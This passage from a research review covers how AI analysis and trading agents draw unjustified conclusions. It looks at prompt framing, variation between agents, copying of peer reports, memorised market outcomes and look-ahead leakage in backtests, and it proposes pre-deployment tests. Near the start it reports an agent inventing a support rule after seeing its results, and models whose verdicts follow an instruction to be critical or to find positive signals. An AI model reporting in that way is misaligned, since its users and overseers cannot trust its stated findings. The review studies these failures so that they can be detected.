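That can't be the whole explanation. The Alizadeh counts imply that the agent declared support in none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule in the plan, but in at least six of the eight such runs where it was told to select. Having a rule in the plan therefore wasn't enough to prevent an unsound verdict, because the agent also had to apply a sound rule at the end. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten in the neutral runs to two in the runs told to select.

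One run made up a rule after seeing its results. It declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. If the estimates were independent and there was no effect, that would happen less than once in a thousand times. But all 18 came from the same surveys. If there was no effect and each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, every count from 0 to 18 would be equally likely, so the chance of 16 or more would be 3/19, or about 16%. An agent that counts how many technical indicators agree on a share makes the same mistake, because the indicators all use the same prices.

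### Wrong conclusions from fixed statistics

Balani and Panda removed the choice of methods by giving a model a finished summary of statistics and asking it to explain what the data showed. They paired each of four summaries with each of four instructions and collected 30 responses for each combination. Another model compared each response with the correct interpretation.

One summary described a clear, consistent effect. With a neutral instruction, none of the 30 responses got it wrong. With an instruction to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, 29 of 30 wrongly treated the effect as suspect.

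Another summary came from a study too small to settle the question. All 30 responses drew a wrong conclusion when instructed to look hard for positive signals, compared with one under the neutral instruction. Oddly, most of the 30 said the study had shown that there was no effect, rather than claiming a positive one. The data couldn't support either conclusion.

Confidence intervals help distinguish evidence of no effect from an inconclusive result. In a larger study that did indicate no effect, the estimated difference on one measure was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.004, which rules out all but tiny effects. In the small study, the estimate was −0.072, with an interval from −0.171 to 0.024. That interval includes zero, but also a negative effect almost as large as the positive one (0.192) in the summary with a clear effect. A trading agent could mistake an inconclusive result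 for evidence of no effect by declaring a strategy worthless after one bad year.

One problem with the experiment is that an instruction to look only for weaknesses practically requires a one-sided report. Another is that each type of data had only one summary, so the 30 responses repeat a single case. In one summary, another variable explained the apparent effect, and none of the 120 responses reached a wrong conclusion under any instruction. But its results were explicitly marked as failing a robustness check, which probably made the right answer easy to find.

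### How much analysts differ on the same data

In a 2024 study, Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. Each team estimated six yearly trends, such as the change in clients' share of trading volume. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary with new data if the method stayed the same. Menkveld and colleagues called the variation between teams that analyse the same data differently the "nonstandard error", and found that it was about as large as the standard error of a typical estimate.

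Two experiments repeated this study with agents, and their results seem to conflict. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) found that agents' results varied much less than the human teams' did. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found sizeable differences between agents.

Only Huang and colleagues used the original data and questions. They made 158 runs of GPT-5.2. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of the dataset without seeing the trades, and a separate program ran the code. The table compares the results with those of the human teams, in percent per year.

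| Trend | Median, agents and teams | Width of the middle half, agents and teams | Width of the middle 80%, agents and teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 and −1.1 | 4.2 and 6.7 | 7.5 and 27.3 |
| Realised spread (a measure of trading cost) | −0.2 and 0.0 | 8.4 and 7.5 | 25.7 and 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 and −3.3 | 0.1 and 1.2 | 0.1 and 3.7 |
| Clients' realised spread | −0.8 and 0.1 | 5.9 and 5.9 | 16.2 and 27.1 |
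| Share of client trades made by market orders | 0.5 and 0.0 | 4.1 and 0.8 | 120.2 and 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 and 0.0 | 4.5 and 21.4 | 11.5 and 248.5 |

These estimates only partly support the claim of lower spread. The middle half of the agents' results was narrower for three trends, the same for one and wider for two, but the agents produced fewer extreme values for five of the six.

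The claim is much better supported for the methods that the agents chose. Huang and colleagues matched each analysis to the closest one on a list of standard choices and recalculated its result. After this change, the middle half of the results spanned a narrower range for the agents on all six trends. For market orders, the range of the agents' middle 80% shrank from 120.2 to 0.5, so their extreme estimates probably came from details outside the list, such as coding mistakes.

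### Why the two experiments differ

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents data to explore on a different investment, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from 2015 to 2024. Only one of the six questions, the one on market efficiency, matched the human study. No human teams had analysed these data, so the experiment can show that agents differ from one another but not whether they differ less than people do.

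Much of the difference between agents came from vague questions. When Gao and Xiao asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6%. Both answers can be correct, because SPY's price rose so much that fewer shares changed hands for more money. The agents within each group almost agreed. Huang and colleagues' question about clients' share of volume left less room for interpretation, because the data labeled client trades.

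Both studies measured spread as the width of the middle half of the results, which also exaggerates such splits. Suppose the results form two tight groups 10.7 points apart. If the smaller group contains more than a quarter of the agents, the middle half spans the gap and is about 10.7 points wide, but if it contains less than a quarter, the width is close to zero. Gao and Xiao reported a width of 10.69 with 40% of agents in the smaller group. With 20%, the width would have been close to zero, although the standard deviation would have fallen only from about 5.2 to 4.3.

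The mix of models matters for the same reason. Half of the Sonnet 4.6 agents measured volume in shares, but only 20% of the Opus 4.6 agents did. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (how strongly one return predicts the next), while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price variation over short and long intervals. Huang and colleagues' main experiment used only one model, so it couldn't include disagreement between models.

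The same researchers added 35 Codex agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Thirty-four of them measured volume in shares, and the width of the middle half of the estimates fell to 1.7 points. The two companies' agents agreed closely on better-defined questions. For example, both found that SPY's quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had fallen by about 6.2% a year.

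In both experiments, however, the agents used a narrow set of methods. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends by fitting a line to the data over time. None averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, which 58% of the human teams had done. This may be partly because the agents were instructed to give an average yearly change. Huang and colleagues' agents also mostly fitted lines, and they rarely removed extreme values or left out the first and last periods.

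### What agreement shows

A low spread means that the analysts made similar choices or that their choices didn't matter. It doesn't mean that the result is right. Agent $i$'s estimate can be written as

$$\hat\theta_i=\theta+D+B+C_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $D$ the luck in the data, $B$ the bias of the method that all the agents share, and $C_i$ the effect of the agent's own choices. The spread between agents depends only on $C_i$. Running more agents and averaging their results reduces the error from $C_i$ but leaves $D$ and $B$ unchanged.

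In a noisy domain, $D$ is often the largest error. If 150 agents calculate a Sharpe ratio in the same way from the same five years of prices, they all get the same answer, and its standard error is still about 0.45.

The human teams aren't a reliable standard of correctness either. Huang and colleagues call any deviation from the teams an "error" but take no position on which side is right. The teams' favourite method can be badly biased. If a quantity alternates between 1 and 2, its relative changes alternate between +100% and −50%, so their average is +25% even though there is no trend. Some of the agents' results may therefore be less spread out than the teams' because the agents avoided this method. For clients' share of volume, almost all the agents' estimates were close to −3.7%, lower than at least three quarters of the teams' estimates. The spread of the estimates can't show whether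 the agents or the teams were closer to the truth.

Agents can also reach agreement by copying. Gao and Xiao had their agents revise their work twice, first after written reviews by other models and then after reading the five highest-rated reports. The reviews led 42% of agents to change a measure but barely changed how widely their estimates varied. Reading the reports reduced that variation much more. For the quoted spread, the interquartile range fell from 0.43 points to 0.008.

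The results on trading volume suggest that the agents were imitating the reports. The five reports used different measures of volume. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. If the reports had argued convincingly for one measure, most of the switches should have been to that measure.

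Copying can also change the answer. In the volatility analysis, only 1% of agents originally adjusted separately for 2020 and 2022, but 96% did so after reading the reports. The median trend, originally 3.1% a year, fell to about 0.2% for agents that analysed volatility directly and 1.2% for those that used its logarithm. The adjustment is defensible because those years were unusual, but a reader who saw only the final reports would think that 150 analysts had arrived at it independently.

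### What the reader of a report can't see

A report usually presents one main result and a few checks, but Claude Code's neutral runs in the immigration study produced between 14 and 107 estimates each. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how many specifications pointed to the opposite one. Each discarded specification may also be an uncounted trial. Fa and Culjak (2026) warn in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents produce plausible analyses faster, and that these can be revised endlessly, with selected results presented as support.

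Published research by people has the same problem. In their later paper, Gao and Xiao used a group of agents to examine ten studies from a leading management journal. One agent listed the possible analysis choices for each study, another rejected the unsound ones, and others ran and checked the remaining combinations. They reproduced the original estimates of all ten studies. But the share of combinations that still gave a result in the published direction with a p-value below 5% ranged from zero in two studies to 78% for one outcome in another.

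In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications with the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those with an alternative definition. The articles mostly didn't mention the analysis choices that mattered most. Five of them called a result robust when their own data didn't support the claim.

A low share doesn't prove that a finding is false. Some specifications used stricter significance tests than the original study, and a real but modest effect will often miss the 5% threshold. The share also counts near-identical specifications separately and depends on the agents' judgement of which choices are sound. Still, readers of the original article couldn't have known that the result was so sensitive to these choices.

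Default choices are harder to notice than discarded ones because the agent may never have considered an alternative. Someone who asked Opus 4.6 about market efficiency 50 times would have received 50 analyses based on variance ratios. The repetition would make the choice look settled, although most Sonnet agents chose a different measure. Even agents that choose the same measure can differ in a detail that reverses the result. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its value rises but its distance from zero falls. Among Gao and Xiao's agents that used autocorrelation, those that measured the distance from zero found a median trend of +1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found −0.6%.

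The reader also can't see how the agent chose its level of confidence. Balani and Panda counted hedging words in their model's reports. Reports on the same clear effect averaged 9.6 hedging words when the model was told to be brutally critical and 2.0 when it was told to look for positive signals. With that same instruction to look for positive signals, reports on the inconclusive study averaged only 1.6. Without seeing the prompt, a reader can't tell whether a cautious report reflects weak data or a request for criticism.

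## Telling inference from memory and market exposure

A trading agent can do well in a backtest without inferring anything from the data. Its model may have memorized what happened from its training data, or the agent may have held shares while the market rose. Counting trials doesn't catch either problem. Researchers check for memory by testing the agent on dates after its training data ends, prompting the model to recall past events, and hiding names and dates. They check for market exposure by comparing the agent's returns with those of the market and of random choices. The largest tests of 2026 found little or no selection skill after allowing for both.

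### Before and after the training cutoff

The simplest test for memory compares an agent's results before and after its model's training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents, including FinMem, on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023. The agents traded shares in the Nasdaq-100 index for half a year in 2021 and half a year in 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but after the cutoff the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

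Memory could explain the drop, but so could chance or ordinary overfitting. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents' results aren't independent because they all traded the same shares in the same two periods. The developers also knew how the 2021 market had turned out when they designed the agents, so they could have overfitted the designs to it.

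In another experiment, which isolates the cause better, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B extra training on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen and from 55% to 77% for Llama. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Training on the test period can therefore inflate a score substantially, although this concentrated training probably has a stronger effect than a few mentions in a huge training set.

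Testing only on data from after the model's training cutoff avoids the problem but leaves little data. Live trading is the cleanest test because future data can't have leaked into the model's training. However, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, points out that a live test can't be rerun for a new model, and gives the 50-day test in the benchmark LiveTradeBench as an example. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from 50 days of data has a standard error of about 2.2, so even an excellent strategy could look worthless.

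### Asking a model what it remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory more directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The prompt contained no news or prices, and the model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability the model assigned to each answer and calculated what they call the lookahead propensity:

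$$LAP=P(\text{up})+P(\text{down})$$

A value near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For example, given only the company Kodak and the date 29 July 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. Kodak had announced the day before that it would receive a US government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July.

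Gao and colleagues asked the same question for each company and date in a large set of news headlines. For headlines from 2012 to 2023, the value was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases and almost zero in about 42%. For those from 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff, it was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases. The model's memories were partly correct, since the direction it recalled predicted actual returns with a t-statistic of 3.53.

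A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for use, Gao and colleagues write a forecast $\hat\mu$ as

$$\hat\mu=\mu+\gamma L\,\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the best forecast from the text alone, $\varepsilon$ the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, $L$ how much of it the model remembers, and $\gamma$ how much of that memory enters the forecast. The outcome is $Y=\mu+\varepsilon$, so the forecast's error is $(1-\gamma L)\varepsilon$ in size. Leakage therefore makes forecasts look most accurate where memory is strongest. The researchers estimate

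$$Y=\beta_1\hat\mu+\beta_2\,LAP+\beta_3\,(LAP\times\hat\mu)+e$$

and treat a positive $\beta_3$ as a sign of leakage, because it means that the forecast is more strongly related to the outcome when the model remembers more.

The model classified 91,357 headlines from before the cutoff as bad, neutral or good for the share price. Each step up this scale was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. When lookahead propensity was one standard deviation higher, this relationship was stronger by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' investment spending based on earnings calls, the relationship was about 12% stronger.

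Press coverage could also explain this result. Models remember heavily reported events best, and headlines about those events may move prices more anyway. Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024, as they would expect if memory were the cause. But the lookahead propensity was almost exactly zero throughout 2024, so the regression had practically no variation to estimate an interaction from. A positive $\beta_3$ is therefore good reason to suspect leakage but doesn't prove it.

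The test can also miss severe leakage. If the predictable part of the outcome has variance $V$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then the slope relating outcomes to forecasts at a given level of memory is

$$\frac{V+\gamma L\sigma^2}{V+\gamma^2L^2\sigma^2}$$

Without leakage, the slope is 1. If $V$ is 1% of $\sigma^2$, the slope rises to 5.5 when $\gamma L$ is 0.1, but falls to 2.0 when $\gamma L$ is 0.5 and returns to 1 when $\gamma L$ is 1. More leakage makes the forecasts vary more, which lowers the slope. Gao and colleagues assume that the slope doesn't fall as memory increases. This assumption is more plausible for headlines, where the forecast can only be −1, 0 or 1, than for forecasts that can take any value.

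### Changing the date

Another approach is to change the date in a prompt and see whether the model's answers change. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models from seven companies monthly snapshots of US economic data, as published at the time. For each month, the models proposed eight trading ideas and stated whether they expected a rise or a fall. Each prompt had four versions: the true date with other clues to the period, the true date without those clues, no date, and a false date 66 months away from the true one.

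The main measure is how much more often a model predicts falls in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. The crisis months come from the financial crisis of 2008–09, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022. If this gap widens when the true date is added to otherwise identical data, the model is using knowledge of the period. Jia also adds a false date to check whether the pessimism follows that date or the real data.

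All six 2026 models showed both effects, as did four of the five 2025 models, but none of the three 2024 models with usable results did. Size didn't explain the difference, since a 2026 Qwen model reacted to dates and a 2025 model of similar active size didn't. In a smaller test on US government bond yields, adding the date widened the gap by up to 63 percentage points.

A model that reacts to a date might be using what people knew at the time, what happened later, or both. An investor in October 2008, for example, knew that a financial crisis was under way, even if a table of economic data didn't show it. Jia acknowledges that the effect reflects knowledge of the period and not necessarily of the outcome.

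Jia also measured how late each model's memory extended. In some cases it stopped as much as eight months before the company's stated cutoff. Testing after the stated date is still safe in those cases, but a before-and-after comparison would count some months as remembered when the model had memorized little about them. The results can also depend on how a model is run. Changing one model's numerical precision made its date effect unstable, so a developer should audit the version that will trade.

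### Hiding names and dates

Developers can try to block memory by masking the clues that trigger it. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) describe BlindTrade, a system that replaces tickers and the names of companies, subsidiaries and products with anonymous codes. Four agents then score S&P 500 shares, and the system checks whether the scores predict returns before using them to build a portfolio.

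Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested masking in the KTD-Fin benchmark. Agents trade shares of the 300 Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index, using only past prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The benchmark has four masking levels: real names and dates, hidden names, hidden dates, and both hidden. Whenever an agent uses a tool, a program translates the codes that replace hidden names and dates, so the tool's output can't reveal them.

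Zhu and colleagues compared masked and unmasked agents over periods of about 43 trading days. The table gives median returns.

| Model and information available | Real names and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash, company identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Step-3.5-Flash, fixed list of candidates with data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Step-3.5-Flash, research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |
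| GPT-5.5, research tools | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0, research tools | −2.97% | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, research tools | −0.40% | −1.44% |

When Step-3.5-Flash was given only company identifiers, it traded if they were real names and held cash if they were codes. The names also affected the reasons it gave. It justified buying the chipmaker SMIC partly by a price jump on 18 October, a date that Zhu and colleagues say it couldn't have recovered from its data. With names and dates hidden, it cited returns and volatility.

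However, masking doesn't prevent unsupported inferences. When Zhu and colleagues hid only the names, the model wrote that "fundamental support remains strong" for one coded share, although it had no data on the company's business.

The effect on returns is harder to interpret. The three other models earned 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points less with masking, perhaps because they lost access to useful memories. But Claude Opus 4.7's annual turnover also rose from 21 to 74 times the value of its portfolio. At the benchmark's fees, the extra trades would cost about 0.9 points over 43 days, nearly all of the drop in its return. GPT-5.5's turnover hardly changed, so trading fees can't explain its lower return.

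Zhu and colleagues checked the masking by asking ten models to identify the share and date in 200 masked cases. No model named the right share on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The best model included the right share among five guesses in 10.2% of cases, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. At most 1.5% of attempts got both the share, within five guesses, and the date, within seven trading days. The masking therefore removes most but not all of the clues, and an agent could still benefit from recognising a famous crash without knowing which share it was looking at.

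### Models trained only on earlier text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text written before the test period. Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 project that trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens filtered by date. Wang cites a study of stock returns that used a model trained only on text from before 1996.

If the filtering works, such a model can't have memorized later events. But training one is expensive, and a long backtest needs either a series of models or a single model whose knowledge becomes increasingly outdated. The results also apply only to the model tested. A stronger model might succeed where a small one fails, and a small model's success doesn't show that a commercial model's backtest is unaffected by memory.

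### News that arrives too early

Even a model with no memory of the period can benefit from look-ahead leakage if its data arrive too early. US markets normally close at 16:00 New York time, but companies often publish results after that. If a backtest matches news to prices by calendar date, an agent can read a headline from 16:05 and trade at the 16:00 price.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and bets on a fall after bad news. In data from 2026, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines by date and traded from one close to the next. When the backtest used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The entire apparent profit came from trades on the 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 1.03% per trade in the faulty backtest.

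Statistical corrections for luck don't catch this kind of error, as Gençay showed by planting a leak. Wang's check looks for it by replaying an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything shown to the agent up to that day changes, information from the future has leaked.

The check's results depend on which days it tests. Wang's agents traded every fifth day. When the check used fixed points in the year, it missed all the planted one-day leaks in the 2026 data. When it used days on which the agents made decisions, it caught all 48 planted leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 tests without a leak.

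### Ten agents on the Chinese market

Once memory and data leaks are under control, a profit may still come from market exposure. A factor regression extends the calculation of alpha and beta to several sources of return. Wang's version is

$$r_p-r_f=\alpha+\beta_1 M+\beta_2 S+\beta_3 G+\beta_4 W+\varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the market's return above cash, $S$ the return of small companies minus the market's, $G$ the same for growth shares, and $W$ the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Suppose an agent beats cash by 14% in a year when the market beats cash by 12% and growth shares beat the market by 10%. If its sensitivities to these two factors are 0.8 and 0.3 and the others are zero, exposure accounts for $0.8\times 12+0.3\times 10=12.6\%$ and alpha for 1.4%.

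KTD-Fin uses a related method that compares shares with one another each day:

$$r_{i,t}=f_t+\sum_{k=1}^{9}x_{i,k,t-1}\lambda_{k,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $f_t$ is the return common to all shares on day $t$, $x_{i,k,t-1}$ measures characteristic $k$ of share $i$ the day before, and $\lambda_{k,t}$ is the return associated with that characteristic. The nine characteristics include momentum, volatility and how easily a share trades. The remaining return, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, counts towards selection skill, weighted by how much of the share the agent held.

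Zhu and colleagues ran ten agents from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden. Five beat the index, which gained 36.9%. The table splits each agent's return into parts, in percentage points averaged over runs, and also lists its annual turnover as a multiple of its portfolio.

| Agent | Market | Style | Selection | Total | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 32 |
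| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 33.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 18.6 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 5.1 | 100 |
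| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

The market and style columns account for essentially all the gains. Every agent earned money from style, including Kimi, which lost money overall. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection figure above zero, and it was only slightly above.

Part of the selection column probably reflects trading costs. The totals are close to the sum of the agents' daily returns after costs, so those costs most likely ended up in the part of the returns that the model doesn't account for. The four agents with the worst selection figures also traded the most. At the benchmark's fees, their trades would have cost about 16 to 22 points over the whole period. Without costs of about 7 points each, Opus and Qwen would have had slightly positive selection figures.

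Small positive figures wouldn't establish skill. If the part of a portfolio's return that comes from individual shares has a volatility of 10% a year, its total over this period has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The top six agents are within about one standard error of zero. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that some agents traded badly than that the others had no skill.

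The attribution totals also differ from the main leaderboard. GPT-5.5's return is 36.9% in the attribution but 61.3% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard compounds returns and takes the median across runs, while the attribution adds up daily contributions and averages the totals. Results for a single agent can evidently vary widely from run to run.

Conventional machine-learning models earned higher total returns than the agents. Of 18 such models trained on earlier data, 14 beat the index. But Zhu and colleagues published the breakdown of returns into market, style and selection only for the language models, so exposure may explain the conventional models' gains too.

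### Ninety-one runs in three US markets

Wang tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, ranging from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones. The agents traded shares in 56 large US companies in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. They made decisions every five trading days, and only some runs included real names and dates.

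None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. This is only weak evidence that the runs had no alpha, because the standard error for a typical run was 7.2% a year, so an alpha would have had to be about 14% to be significant. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the true average is unlikely to be much above zero.

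Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with an expected 50th for an agent without skill. Shares that the agents sold outperformed the S&P 500 by an average of 0.32% over the next five trading days (t = 2.2), which suggests that the sales were badly timed.

The agents often looked skilled because they held a lot of cash. The S&P 500 fund fell 18.6% in 2022, and all six models lost less on average, mainly because they owned fewer shares. In 2020, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule gained 67.4% that year, more than any agent.

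Wang chose the 56 companies from today's largest, so the list favours past winners, which gave both the agents and the rules an advantage. Holding all 56 equally returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. The agents still showed no alpha despite this advantage.

Memory didn't help much either. GPT-5.6 Luna got the direction right 75% of the time when asked, without any data, how shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. But its forecasts didn't improve when Wang added real names. It lost an average of 9.7% in 2022 with names and dates visible, compared with 3.7% when they were hidden. A model using its memory of a falling market should have held fewer shares, but Luna held more.

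These results are compatible with Jia's and with those of Gao and colleagues. A date can make a model's answers about the economy more pessimistic, and a remembered event can affect how it interprets a headline, without helping it choose among 56 shares. Developers therefore need to test for memory in the task the agent will perform. Wang's agents had no tools or long-term memory, and the study didn't include the largest models.

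### Two decades of data

A longer test can show whether an agent's success depends on a particular period. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers 2004 to 2024. They used it to test FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, with GPT-4o models.

The new test began with the period from October 2022 to April 2023, for which FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla shares. This time, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both results were better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. But on Microsoft, FinMem lost 7.1% with GPT-4o mini, while holding the shares gained 21.2%.

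Famous companies are a biased sample because people choose them partly for their past success. For the long test, Li and colleagues used historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. They selected shares in several ways, such as at random or by recent performance, and reported the average result per share.

For randomly selected stocks, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. For recent winners, the ratios were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts from past values alone, had ratios of 0.26 and 0.54 respectively. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's highest estimated alpha was 6.6% a year, for recent winners (p = 0.35).

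GPT-4o's training data probably included accounts of much of this period. Li and colleagues did not remove that advantage, but argue that it makes the poor results more convincing. The argument is reasonable, although Wang's experiment shows that a model may remember a period without profiting from it.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The evidence for falling markets is thin, because they counted a calendar year as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, and 2008 was the only such year in the period. The study also covers only two agent designs, both of which trade one share at a time and use models that are old by the standards of late 2026.

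### Signals that survive

Wang describes a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT models scored headlines published after their training cutoff. The scores predicted later price movements, especially for small companies. Memory can't explain this result. However, small companies' shares usually cost more to trade, so the profit may be smaller than the predictions suggest.

Wang found a weaker signal among large companies. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the tone of headlines had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return (t = 2.5), even when the backtest used correct publication times. But 82% of the top-ranked shares changed each day, so a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would erase the gain. Memory could also have contributed to the correlation if the test included headlines from 2020 and 2022, before the model's cutoff.

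Speed might help an agent that receives news immediately. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, prices moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. Wang found no measurable profit from trading after that move. Trading within minutes showed no clear gain either, but the five-minute data covered only 58 trading days and 38 earnings events.

A single successful run is weak evidence even after the cutoff. GPT-5.6 Luna traded the 2026 market six times under the same rules, with names hidden. One run had an alpha of 11.1% a year with a t-statistic of 1.7, while the alphas of the other five ranged from −4.0% to 4.8%.

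### What published tests leave out

Most published tests of trading with language models lack the controls needed to interpret their results. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 91 papers on the subject, 75 of which contained a trading test. Of those tests, 51% deducted no trading costs, 40% used a flat rate, and 9% estimated costs from data. The median test lasted 12 months, and 18 papers used six months or less. Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for leakage, and reported a number of trials.

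Before coding any paper, Zhang published five predictions. Two were correct and three failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The median test lasts 12 months or less | Correct: 12 months |
| Most papers with possible memory of the test period don't address it | Correct: 50 of 51 had no control |
| Fewer than 10% report how many trials they made, and fewer than 5% adjust for them | Failed: 40% and 9% |
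| Longer tests have lower Sharpe ratios | Failed: correlation −0.10, p = 0.36 |
| Papers that deduct costs have lower Sharpe ratios | Failed: medians 1.62 and 3.46, p = 0.10 |

The figure of 50 out of 51 partly reflects how Zhang selected the papers. It covers only those whose tests weren't known to come after the training cutoff, which excludes papers that used the most common control. Of all 75 papers, 54 (72%) either didn't mention leakage or acknowledged it without controlling for it.

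The 40% for reporting trials is also generous. Of the 23 papers that gave a count without adjusting their results, 13 counted repeated runs of the same configuration, and only ten counted the different strategies or settings they tried. Those ten and the seven that adjusted their results make 17 papers, or 23%, that disclosed or corrected for their search, which is still more than Zhang predicted.

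Zhang used language models to code the papers and a script to check that each supporting quotation appeared in the paper. A second coding of 18 papers agreed with the first in at least 89% of cases for every field Zhang compared. The papers came from a curated collection rather than a systematic search, so the percentages may not apply to the whole field. Zhang sells research tools in this area, but released the data so others could check the results.

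The two failed predictions about Sharpe ratios are weak evidence about whether short tests or missing costs inflate results. Only 13 papers gave a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and only two of those hadn't deducted costs. The prediction about costs could have passed only if one of those two papers had the highest ratio of the 13 and the other had the second or third highest.

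## Tests for unjustified inferences before deployment

Profit is too noisy to show quickly whether an agent reasons well. It takes about nineteen years of daily bets to distinguish a forecaster who is right 52% of the time from one who guesses at random. An evaluator can learn more in a few days by testing the agent on cases where the evaluator already knows the best response. The evaluator judges each decision by what the agent could have known at the time, so a bad inference counts as an error even if the outcome is good.

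| Test | What the evaluator does | Correct response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-free case | Removes everything that predicts the outcome | Abstain | False-action rate |
| Planted signal | Adds a signal of known strength | Act in proportion to the evidence | Gap from the best possible response |
| Irrelevant change | Alters names, order or an unrelated past case | Keep the same decision | Changed decisions, compared with plain reruns |
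| Relevant change | Removes or reverses evidence | Trade less, or the other way | Size and direction of the change |
| Audit of reasons | Checks each stated reason, then removes it | Cite only available facts that affect the decision | Share of reasons that pass |

### Cases with no signal

An evaluator can build a signal-free case by shuffling real data, as Rewolinski and colleagues did with eleven published datasets. However, shuffling daily returns breaks up the calm and turbulent periods of real markets. The evaluator can instead keep the returns in order and give each one a random sign, which keeps the sizes of the moves realistic but makes their direction unpredictable.

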